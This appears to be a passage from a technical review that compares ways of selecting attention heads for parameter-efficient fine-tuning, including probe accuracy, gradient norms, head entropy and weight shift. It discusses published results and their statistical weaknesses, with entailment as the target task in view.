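Yin and colleagues call CLUTRR relatively easy and suggest that a model can learn it without task-specific heads. That would explain why the choice of heads mattered little, but not why probe-ranked heads did worse in all three models than every other choice except the best-probed layer. Probe ranking may also have done poorly because the probes read each head after a complete answer, while on CLUTRR the tuned model has to produce the answer itself. The heads that help to work out a relationship may not be the ones that react to a wrong one.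 But MQuAKE also requires the model to produce an answer, and probe ranking helped there.

The comparison also doesn't fully separate the effect of choosing heads from the effect of choosing layers, because it has no random set drawn from the same layers as the probe-ranked heads. Yin and colleagues tried two other random sampling methods, which either took the same number of heads from each layer or favoured the more important layers. Both did worse than uniform sampling. Favouring important layers should have helped if only the choice of layers mattered, so this is modest evidence that the particular heads matter too.

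### What CLUTRR and MQuAKE suggest about entailment

CLUTRR and MQuAKE are closer to entailment than TruthfulQA is, because the correct answer depends on information given in the prompt. Suppose that in a CLUTRR story, Tom is Ann's brother and Lucy is his daughter. The answer *Lucy is Ann's niece* is correct if it follows from the story, with the story as premise and the answer as hypothesis. In MQuAKE, the imagined fact is part of the premise, and the model also has to supply a fact it already knows.

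Probe ranking helped on only one of these two tasks, so it is unclear whether it would help on entailment. CLUTRR is probably the better guide for sentence pairs whose label depends on combining two statements. MQuAKE may be closer to SNLI's photo captions, where the label often depends on ordinary knowledge about the scene. The model doesn't choose between fixed labels such as *yes* and *no* in either task.

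Yin and colleagues compared the head choices only with offsets. Offsets can't pass on the label that a probe reads, so there is less reason to expect probe ranking to work with them than with any other form of tuning. Training the heads' full output slices might increase the advantage of probe-ranked heads over random ones. But it could also shrink that advantage, because full slices give random heads far more capacity to learn the task.

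The LOFIT experiments also compared ways of choosing heads only at 3% of heads and at one training-set size per task. With 100 or fewer examples of CLUTRR or MQuAKE, LOFIT did better than LoRA and than RED, a method that trains scaling factors and offsets without selecting heads. This would fit Tamkin and colleagues' suggestion that small datasets force fine-tuning to rely on existing features. But LOFIT also trains far fewer parameters than either method, which could explain the result instead, and there was no random-head run at the same sizes to separate the two explanations.

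The evidence on forgetting has the same gap. After training on TruthfulQA, the chat version of Llama 2-7B averaged 60.5% on three other question sets with LOFIT and 58.8% with LoRA, compared with 60.0% before training. LOFIT evidently did little harm, but training equally few offsets on random heads might have done just as little.

All three models date from 2023 or early 2024. Stronger models make fewer mistakes on ordinary entailment pairs, so there is less room for improvement whichever heads are fine-tuned. A new comparison would need pairs that the model still gets wrong fairly often.

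### Heads borrowed from another task

Someone with a ranking for truthfulness might hope to reuse it for entailment. Yin and colleagues tested this kind of reuse by choosing heads with LOFIT on one task and training offsets for those heads on another.

In all three models, heads chosen for the task itself did significantly better on TruthfulQA and MQuAKE than heads chosen for a different task. Using another task's heads lowered TruthfulQA scores by up to about 10 points, and in Llama 2-13B these heads could do worse than random ones. On CLUTRR, heads chosen for other tasks worked about as well as those chosen for CLUTRR.

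Any two tasks shared less than a third of their selected heads, though more than chance would produce. In each model, the heads for a task tended to cluster in neighbouring layers, and in the two Llama models the clusters for different tasks were in clearly different places. Repeating the selection on the same task with another random seed gave nearly the same heads.

These heads were ranked by scaling factors, so probe rankings might transfer better or worse. Still, a ranking for true and false answers is a poor substitute for one made with entailment labels. If the choice of heads matters as little for entailment as it does for CLUTRR, the substitution would do little damage.

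### Decoding against ablation in a robot arm

*Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* is one of the few papers to compare heads chosen by decoding with heads chosen by their causal effect. The models control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. The main training data for each task were 20 demonstrations by a human operator.

The ranking measures how well a head's output predicts the robot's next movement. For each moment in a demonstration, the procedure finds the $k$ moments in other demonstrations where the head's output was most similar, and averages the movements made at those moments. The head's score is the squared difference between this average and the operator's actual movement. The experimenters fine-tuned the 20 of the 144 heads with the lowest scores, together with MLP layers.

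The paper compares three ways of choosing heads on the task of placing a marker in a mug. The untuned model succeeded in 10% of trials. After tuning, it succeeded in 32 of 40 trials (80%) both with heads chosen by decoding and with heads chosen by a search that optimised task performance. It succeeded in only 6 of 40 (15%) with heads chosen by ablation, which added noise to each head and measured the damage. The paper's text calls all three methods comparable, so the 15% may be an error.

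If the figure is right, a plausible explanation is that ablation finds the heads that support what a model already does. When a model almost always fails at a task, those heads may have little to do with succeeding at it, whereas decoding can find useful information that the model doesn't yet act on. An entailment model that is already right 85% of the time has much more successful behavior for ablation to trace to particular heads.

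The choice of heads may not explain the result, though. Tuning only the selected heads' queries, without the MLP layers, left the success rate at 10%. The paper describes the tuned MLP layers as those associated with the selected heads, so choosing different heads may also have changed which MLP layers were tuned.

The experiment also lacks a run that tunes random heads. Tuning 20 heads worked better than tuning all 144 (72.5% against 45%), which suggests that tuning a small set helps but doesn't show that these 20 heads are better than another 20. The experimenters had earlier tried ranking heads by how well they classified examples as belonging to the target task or to another, which is more like an entailment probe. The best 20 heads voting together reached 86.75% accuracy, and a random 20 reached 82.5%. The experimenters judged this gap too small to be useful and dropped that ranking.

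### Whether the ranking survives fine-tuning

Probes score the heads before training starts. If training moved the label to other heads, the original ranking would soon be out of date.

With offsets, the tuned heads can keep their scores exactly. A probe reads an offset head as

$$w\cdot(z+v)+b=w\cdot z+(b+w\cdot v)$$

so changing the constant from $b$ to $b-w\cdot v$ restores every prediction. This holds for tuned heads in the lowest tuned layer, whose inputs haven't changed. Untuned heads in that layer and all heads below it don't change at all. Only heads in higher layers can move up or down the ranking, because the offsets alter what reaches them.

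Jo and Myaeng drew heat maps of the accuracy of BERT's attention heads before and after fine-tuning the whole encoder. The overall pattern stayed the same and became stronger. Regions with accurate heads became more accurate, and neighbouring heads improved slightly, whether the classifier used the last layer or the top heads. They conclude that fine-tuning builds on heads that are already good instead of training arbitrary ones.

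The maps support that conclusion for layers more than for single heads. Jo and Myaeng sorted the heads within each layer by accuracy, with the best head on the left. If they sorted each map separately, two heads in the same layer could swap places without any visible change. A head's accuracy can also rise because its input from earlier layers now encodes the label more clearly, even if its own weights barely changed.

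Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, put numbers on the similarity. Their probes predicted whether an answer agreed with a supplied context or contradicted it, which is close to an entailment label. They compared the language models Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with versions that other developers had further trained to handle images or sound:

| Models compared | Data for the probes | Correlation of scores |
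|---|---|---|
| Base model and its descendants | Same or matched dataset | 0.77 to 0.98 |
| Vicuna-7B and its descendants | Different datasets | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, an unrelated model | Different datasets | 0.04 to 0.08 |

Even when two sets of scores are highly correlated, their lists of top heads can differ in many places near the cut-off. If the scores in a model with 1,024 heads are roughly normally distributed, two top-48 lists share about 30 heads at a correlation of 0.9 and about 14 at 0.6, compared with about two for random lists. The drop from the first row to the second combines a change of dataset with a change from text to images, so it doesn't show how much two text datasets, such as SNLI and MultiNLI, would disagree.

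A more serious problem with these scores is that Choi and colleagues divided the attention block's output into head-sized pieces after the output projection, so each score mixes contributions from every head in the layer. Huang found the same mistake in a program for ablating heads. The correlations show that readable information stayed in the same places within the block's output, but not that individual heads kept their ranks.

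Choi and colleagues' explanation probably applies to heads as well. Further training changed the attention weights very little, with an average difference of about 0.03 between Vicuna-7B and its descendants, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. Such small changes are unlikely to reorganise what each head outputs. Training a few heads at a high learning rate could change those heads much more, so an experimenter who tunes full slices should refit the probes afterwards.

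The ranking also has to stay similar when it is computed from different examples. In the robot experiments, lists of the top 20 heads from different subsets of the demonstrations shared between 54% and 82% of their heads, while random lists would share about 14%. Most of the heads that differed were ranked near the cut-off.

### Choosing training data instead of heads

Probe-ranked heads can guide the choice of fine-tuning examples instead of being tuned themselves. In *Probing and Boosting Large Language Models Capabilities via Attention Heads*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used probes to find the heads that best predict which of five abilities a text calls for, such as mathematical reasoning or reading comprehension. They broke complex tasks down into these abilities and selected training examples to match.

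On two broad benchmarks, models trained on the selected examples scored 1 to 1.5 points higher than models trained on examples chosen by LESS, a gradient-based method, and 5 to 6 points higher than models trained with other selection methods based on internal activations. This is evidence that probe-ranked heads carry useful information about a task. The comparison doesn't test whether those heads are the best ones to train, since a head with high probe accuracy can sort examples well even if the model never uses its output.

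### No direct test with entailment labels

No published study seems to have fine-tuned heads ranked by entailment probes. The closest work with entailment data, *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021), trains selected heads to attend to the words that people highlighted when explaining a label. The researchers instead chose heads by supervising each one in turn to see which benefited most, then trying sets of one to 12 heads with five random seeds each.

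That procedure directly measures the benefit of training each head, so it needs no assumption about what a probe's accuracy means. It is practical for a few heads in one layer, but testing every head in Llama 2-7B would take 1,024 separate training runs. It also tests heads one at a time, and the researchers acknowledge that the heads that help most individually may not form the best set.

Testing probe ranking on entailment would take far fewer runs, but it would need more than one random set of heads. Suppose that the accuracy from tuning random heads varies between sets with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that probe-ranked heads are truly 2.4 points better than the random average, as they were across the three tasks that Yin and colleagues tested. A single random set would then beat the probe-ranked heads about one time in five. With 20 random sets, the standard error of the random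 average falls to 0.7 points, and a test set of 10,000 SNLI pairs adds about 0.3 points of error to each accuracy. Drawing half of the random sets from the same layers as the probe-ranked heads would also show whether probe ranking selects good heads or only good layers.

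## Other ways to choose heads for tuning

Even if choosing heads by probe accuracy works better than choosing them at random, another score might work better still. Researchers have also ranked heads or layers by causal importance, gradient size, how strongly a head's output favours one answer, and how far the weights moved in an earlier training run.

### Choosing a place by its causal importance

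In 2023, Hase and colleagues used causal tracing to locate facts in GPT-J and found that the results were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Causal importance may therefore be a poor guide to where to train.

They also criticised the many researchers who located a fact, edited the model there, and took a successful edit as confirmation of the location. A successful edit doesn't show that edits work better where the localization is stronger, that the edit had to be made there, or that no other place would have been better. Likewise, if tuning the top-ranked heads improves a model, that alone is little evidence for the ranking.

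Later results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing in two models that write by filling in masked words. Across the layers of LLaDA, tracing scores and editing success had a correlation of 0.98. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because editing kept working in layers where the tracing scores had dropped. Two other measures of causal importance, one that used gradients and one that knocked out MLP layers, closely agreed with tracing in both models, so using either of them instead would not have helped in Dream.

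Noise may be part of the problem. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris using three different prompts, and the results pointed to layers 16, 12 and 20. Three prompts are a small sample, but a score that shifts by several layers when the wording changes can't reliably predict the best layer. Anyone ranking heads for entailment, by any score, should repeat the ranking with a second template.

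*Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that most editing studies deal with single facts, so their findings may not apply to other kinds of learning, such as learning to judge entailment.

### Gradient norm

A more direct approach is to ask how quickly training a head would reduce the loss. If $\theta_h$ stands for the head's weights, the score is the length of their gradient:

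$$s_{\text{grad}}(h)=\lVert\nabla_{\theta_h}L\rVert$$

As derived earlier, training the heads with the largest gradients makes the loss fall fastest at the start. *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* tests whether this early advantage lasts. The researchers computed the gradients once, before training, and then tuned the top half of the heads, the bottom half, or a random half drawn separately within each layer. They trained for 400 to 600 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training reinforces the ones that score well.

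These are the accuracies on test questions like those used in training:

| Model and task | Before tuning | Bottom half | Random half | Top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 26.6% | 30.9% | 38.6% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, following instructions | 41.7% | 47.0% | 51.6% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, coding | 53.7% | 57.8% | 58.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 42.4% | 50.8% | 53.3% | 56.9% |
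| Qwen3-4B, following instructions | 50.5% | 52.5% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, coding | 64.6% | 67.1% | 66.7% | 69.8% |

The top half beat the bottom half in every case, by 5.8 points on average. It beat the random half in five of six cases, and by 2.7 points on average across all six. A random half contains about half of the top-ranked heads, so its score should fall roughly midway between the other two, as it did. The advantage over a random selection might be larger with fewer heads. Shi and colleagues tuned smaller top-ranked sets, but not random sets of the same size.

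The exception is mathematics on the smaller model, where the random half also did 2.5 points better on a separate benchmark. This could be luck, because the top half's scores are averages over three seeds, while the random half has a single score. On benchmarks from other sources, the top half scored higher in four of six comparisons. Its largest lead was 15.1 points on coding, where tuning the random half made the model worse than before. Across the other five, the top half's average lead was only 0.6 points.

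In Mistral-7B, the top half beat the bottom half by 16.4 points at following instructions, but there was no random half to compare with.

Heads with small gradients seem to need more than a higher learning rate. Shi and colleagues more than doubled the rate for the bottom half, which helped in some cases but generally didn't close the gap. They also used the Adam optimiser, which already adjusts each weight's step for the typical size of its gradient.

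For models trained with Adam, the sum of the absolute values of a head's gradients might be a better score than the gradient norm. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount $\eta$, so the loss falls by roughly $\eta\sum_i|g_i|$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of weight $i$. For example, if two heads have four weights each, with gradients of $(2,0,0,0)$ and $(0.9,0.9,0.9,0.9)$, the first has the larger gradient norm (2 versus 1.8). But Adam's first step would lower the loss more on the second head, by roughly $3.6\eta$ versus $2\eta$.

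Gradient rankings from separate samples of the same task had correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. Rankings from different tasks had correlations of 0.88 to 0.96, so most of what the score measures isn't specific to the task. If this holds for entailment, a gradient ranking made with entailment labels would look much like one made with mathematics problems. LOFIT's selections varied much more from task to task.

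Shi and colleagues also ranked five candidate layers in each of three Qwen3 base models, first by gradient norm and then by the measured benefit of training each layer alone. The two rankings matched exactly in the 4-billion-parameter model, which had a 1 in 120 chance of happening at random. The rank correlation was 0.6 in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 in the 8-billion-parameter model. The test is small, but it compares a score directly with the gain from tuning.

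### Avoiding redundant heads

The gradient norm scores each head separately, so it could select ten heads that all do the same thing. In Selective LoRA, Luo and colleagues combined a gradient score with a rule meant to prevent this.

They attach a rank-1 update to each head's value slice, made from a random vector $A$, which stays fixed, and a trainable vector $B^{(h)}$ that starts at zero. The model's output is therefore unchanged at first. One backward pass per example then gives the score:

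$$I(h)=\sum_i\lVert\nabla_{B^{(h)}}\ell_i\rVert^2$$

For a head with 128-number outputs, this needs only 128 gradient values, far fewer than a full slice's gradient contains. However, squaring before summing over examples hides conflicts between them. If one sentence pair has a gradient of 3 and another has $-3$, they add 18 to the score, even though any small change that helps one pair hurts the other equally. Shi and colleagues' score uses the gradient of the average loss, so the two gradients would cancel and the head would score zero.

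To choose the heads, Luo and colleagues first divide the total among the layers. If $\Phi_L$ is the sum of the scores in layer $L$, the layer's share is

$$p_L=\frac{\Phi_L^{\tau}}{\sum_{L'}\Phi_{L'}^{\tau}}$$

If there are eight heads to choose and two layers score 30 and 10, setting $\tau=1$ gives six heads to the first layer and two to the second, while $\tau=0$ gives four to each. Within each layer, the procedure shortlists high-scoring heads, then repeatedly picks the one whose pattern of squared gradients is least like the patterns of those already chosen.

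This rule may miss many duplicates. It compares heads only within a layer, and it compares their gradients entry by entry. The fifth number in one head's output has no fixed relation to the fifth number in another's, so two heads could do the same job and still look different. Comparing what the heads add to the residual stream would avoid this problem.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text. The model had to find the right place to click in a screenshot. They tuned 28 of its 112 key-value heads at four image sizes:

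| Heads tuned | Largest images | Second largest | Third largest | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 15.0% | 9.0% | 9.1% |
| Random | 34.4% | 28.4% | 21.9% | 16.9% |
| One random head per layer | 34.1% | 27.8% | 20.3% | 17.9% |
| Attention matches the correct area | 32.9% | 26.0% | 20.1% | 16.2% |
| Gradient score with diversity rule | 37.4% | 31.0% | 24.4% | 18.2% |

Tuning the selected heads beat tuning heads drawn at random from the whole model by 2.4 points on average, or about 14 of the 581 test screenshots. Tuning random heads produced 83% of the total improvement.

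The fourth row of results is evidence against probe ranking. Tuning heads whose attention already fell on the correct part of the image worked less well than tuning random heads at every size. Like probe accuracy, this score favours heads that already show the right answer. However, the gaps are small, and every column uses the same 581 screenshots.

Attention patterns were more useful in Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*. Their prompts contain four labelled examples followed by a new one. They select a head if the last token gives the four label words more than this share of its attention:

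$$T=\frac{k}{k+\log n}$$

Here $k$ is the number of examples and $n$ is the number of tokens, so a 200-token prompt with four examples needs a share of 43%. Training then pushes the selected heads' attention towards the correct labels. Applying this training to all heads instead lowered average accuracy from 80.1% to 70.4% in Llama 3-8B and from 76.9% to 75.6% in Falcon3-7B, and made almost no difference in a 14-billion-parameter model. Selection may help mainly by not training heads that serve other functions. The comparison didn't include a random set of heads, which would have tested this.

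### Heads that stay uncertain

*Where CoT Reasoning Commits* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the best heads to tune are the ones that don't favour any answer, which seems to contradict the idea behind probe ranking.

They multiply each head's contribution to the residual stream by the model's output matrix $W_U$ and keep only the scores for the answer options, such as A to D. A softmax turns these into probabilities, and their entropy measures how undecided the head is:

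$$p_k=\mathrm{softmax}_k\!\left(z\,W_O^{(l,h)}W_U\right),\qquad H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

The entropy is zero if the head's output points to a single option and reaches its maximum if all the options are equally likely. Zhang and colleagues tracked it at every step while the model reasoned through 40 questions. They then picked the 30 heads that most consistently had low entropy (settled heads) and the 30 that most consistently had high entropy (uncertain heads). They tuned all four slices of one group or the other, or of 30 random heads:

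| Model and task | Before tuning | Settled heads | Random heads | Uncertain heads | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, mixed reasoning | 54.2% | 65.9% | 66.4% | 69.6% | 70.9% |
| Llama 2-7B, algebra | 20.4% | 24.4% | 22.9% | 25.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama 2-7B, science | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, mixed reasoning | 79.3% | 82.2% | 84.5% | 84.9% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, algebra | 53.1% | 59.4% | 59.9% | 61.2% | 55.5% |
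| Qwen3-8B, science | 71.0% | 77.0% | 79.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% |

Uncertain heads beat settled heads in all six rows, and settled heads did worse than random ones in five. Uncertain heads beat random heads by an average of 3.2 points in Llama 2 but only 0.8 in Qwen3. Zhang and colleagues drew three random sets of heads for Llama 2, and the sets' scores had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.2 points, so the advantage there is probably real. They didn't repeat the draws for Qwen3, and the 0.8-point advantage could easily be chance. In Qwen3, uncertain heads chosen on one dataset and tuned on another did no better than random heads.

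The paper's abstract says that tuning 30 uncertain heads recovers over 98% of the performance of full fine-tuning. That describes the first row, where uncertain heads scored 69.6% and full fine-tuning scored 70.9%. But the model scored 54.2% before training, so tuning uncertain heads achieved 92% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and tuning random heads achieved 73%.

This result challenges probe ranking because a head whose output clearly favours the right answer should also have an accurate probe. If these heads have the most accurate probes, the ranking selects the heads that gain least from training.

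However, low entropy and high probe accuracy are different things. Entropy ignores the correct labels and uses the model's own output matrix, while a probe learns its own direction from the labels. Here are two invented heads in an entailment model that answers *yes* or *no*:

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| *Yes* score minus *no* score, entailed pairs | 0.1 | 5 |
| *Yes* score minus *no* score, contradicted pairs | −0.1 | 5 |
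| Entropy (maximum 0.69) | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Probe accuracy | 100% | 50% |

Head A barely favours either answer, so it counts as uncertain, but its slight preference is always right, so a probe can predict every answer from it. Head B strongly favours *yes* for every pair, so it counts as certain but is useless to a probe. An experimenter would choose head A by either rule. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the rules directly, which would mean computing both scores for the same heads and tuning the heads on which the scores disagree.

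Their explanation for the result also doesn't account for why one head gains more than another. They argue that settled heads have little to learn from because the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's answer scores is small when the model is confident and right. This gradient is $p-e_y$, where $p$ contains the predicted probabilities and $e_y$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. But $p$ is the prediction of the whole model, so $p-e_y$ is the same whichever head the experimenter trains. The difference in gains depends on how each head's output affects the answer scores, which Zhang and colleagues didn't estimate.

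They also report that training lowered the entropy of uncertain heads by 0.098 on average and that of settled heads by only 0.012. But the entropy of settled heads started near zero, so it could not fall much.

### How far the weights moved

ALPS, a method from Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ALPS*, compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning on the task. For each head it computes the product $M=W_QW_K^{\top}W_V$ in both versions, turns each product into a probability distribution with a softmax, and measures the distance between them:

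$$s(h)=W_1\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}(M_{\text{base}}),\ \mathrm{softmax}(M_{\text{tuned}})\right)$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount of movement that turns one distribution into the other. The method tunes the 10% of heads with the largest distances, starting again from the original model.

The scoring step needs no activations, which Chen and colleagues present as a way to avoid depending on task data, but it does need a model already fine-tuned on the task. Fine-tuning requires labels and far more compute than training probes, so the method saves effort only if a fine-tuned model already exists or the ranking can be reused.

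The table shows averages over eight benchmark scores for instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and coding:

| Attention heads tuned | Llama 3.2-1B | Llama 3.2-3B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.3% | 49.8% |
| Random 10% | 27.3% | 39.7% | 50.4% |
| 10% with the largest weight shift | 29.3% | 40.7% | 52.4% |
| All | 26.5% | 39.0% | 51.2% |

All of these runs also trained weights outside the attention heads, so even the first row shows a fine-tuned model. The selected heads beat random ones by one to two points, which is a small gain but a large share of what tuning attention contributed. Also training random heads raised the average by 0.8 points, while also training the selected heads raised it by 2.5.

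Unlike the other studies, ALPS also compares forgetting after tuning with selected heads and with random ones. On two tests of general knowledge, Llama 3.1-8B averaged 73.2% before fine-tuning, 58.8% after tuning with random heads and 61.1% with the selected ones. The selected heads also did better in the two smaller models, by 2.2 and 4.2 points. So the choice of heads, and not just their number, can reduce forgetting, although most of the loss remained.

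Weight shift is closely related to the gradient norm, because one step of plain gradient descent changes a head's weights by $\eta$ times their gradient, and a full training run consists of many such steps. Yin and colleagues tried a similar idea, ranking heads by offset size, but it hardly beat random choice, perhaps because their training sets were so small.

### One number for every head

An experimenter can also skip the selection. Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*, freeze the model and train a single number $\beta$ for each head:

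$$z^{(l,h)}\leftarrow\left(1+\beta^{(l,h)}\right)z^{(l,h)}$$

For Llama 3.2-1B, that is 512 trainable numbers. They start at zero, and a penalty keeps them close to it. For a head that outputs 128 numbers, LOFIT needs 128 times as many factors.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested this on six text-classification tasks, such as recognising phishing links and the sentiment of film reviews, and averaged the results over four models. With 10 training examples, the method scored 75.0% and the best alternative, a variant of LoRA, scored 71.2%. With 30 examples it led by 2.0 points. With 100 it was slightly behind ordinary LoRA, and from about 300 examples other methods did better. One number per head is therefore too restrictive for someone training on all of SNLI.

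A stronger penalty sets most of the numbers to zero, so the training itself selects the heads. In Llama 3.2-1B, with 100 phishing examples, changing one head improved accuracy by about two points, and changing five by about four.

Two heads in layer 15 received large positive values on all four tasks that Oikarinen and colleagues examined. Removing both heads lowered average accuracy from 70.7% to 66.8%. Although the model clearly relies on these heads, doubling their outputs raised accuracy only to 71.7%, a gain about a quarter the size of the loss from removing them.

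Like LOFIT's factors, these numbers can't make the model use a label it ignores, but training a head's output slice could. For entailment, reweighting therefore suits a model that already relies on the right heads but gives them too little weight.

### Comparing the scores

Of these research groups, only Yin and colleagues also tuned heads chosen by probe accuracy. The advantages in the table come from different models, tasks and numbers of heads, so a larger advantage doesn't mean a better score.

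| Score | What it measures | Needs labels? | Needs a backward pass? | Average advantage over random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | How well a linear classifier reads the label from the head | Yes | No | 2.4 points |
| Learned scaling factors | How much training rescales the head's output | Yes | Yes, a training run | 4.0 points |
| Gradient norm | How fast the loss falls when the head's training starts | Yes, or a reward | Yes | 2.7 points |
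| Gradient score with diversity rule | The same for a small update, favouring dissimilar heads | Yes | Yes | 2.4 points |
| High answer entropy | How evenly the head's output supports the options | No | No | 3.2 points (Llama 2), 0.8 (Qwen3) |
| Weight shift | How far fine-tuning moved the head's weights | For the earlier fine-tuning | For the earlier fine-tuning | 1.7 points |
| Attention to the correct image area | Whether the head's attention falls on the answer | Yes | No | −1.6 points |
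| Attention to label words | Whether the head's attention falls on labels in the prompt | Yes, in the prompt | No | Not tested |
| One trained number per head | Whether strengthening or weakening the head helps | Yes | Yes, a training run | Not tested |
| Causal tracing | How far restoring a layer's state recovers the answer | Yes | No | Not tested on heads |
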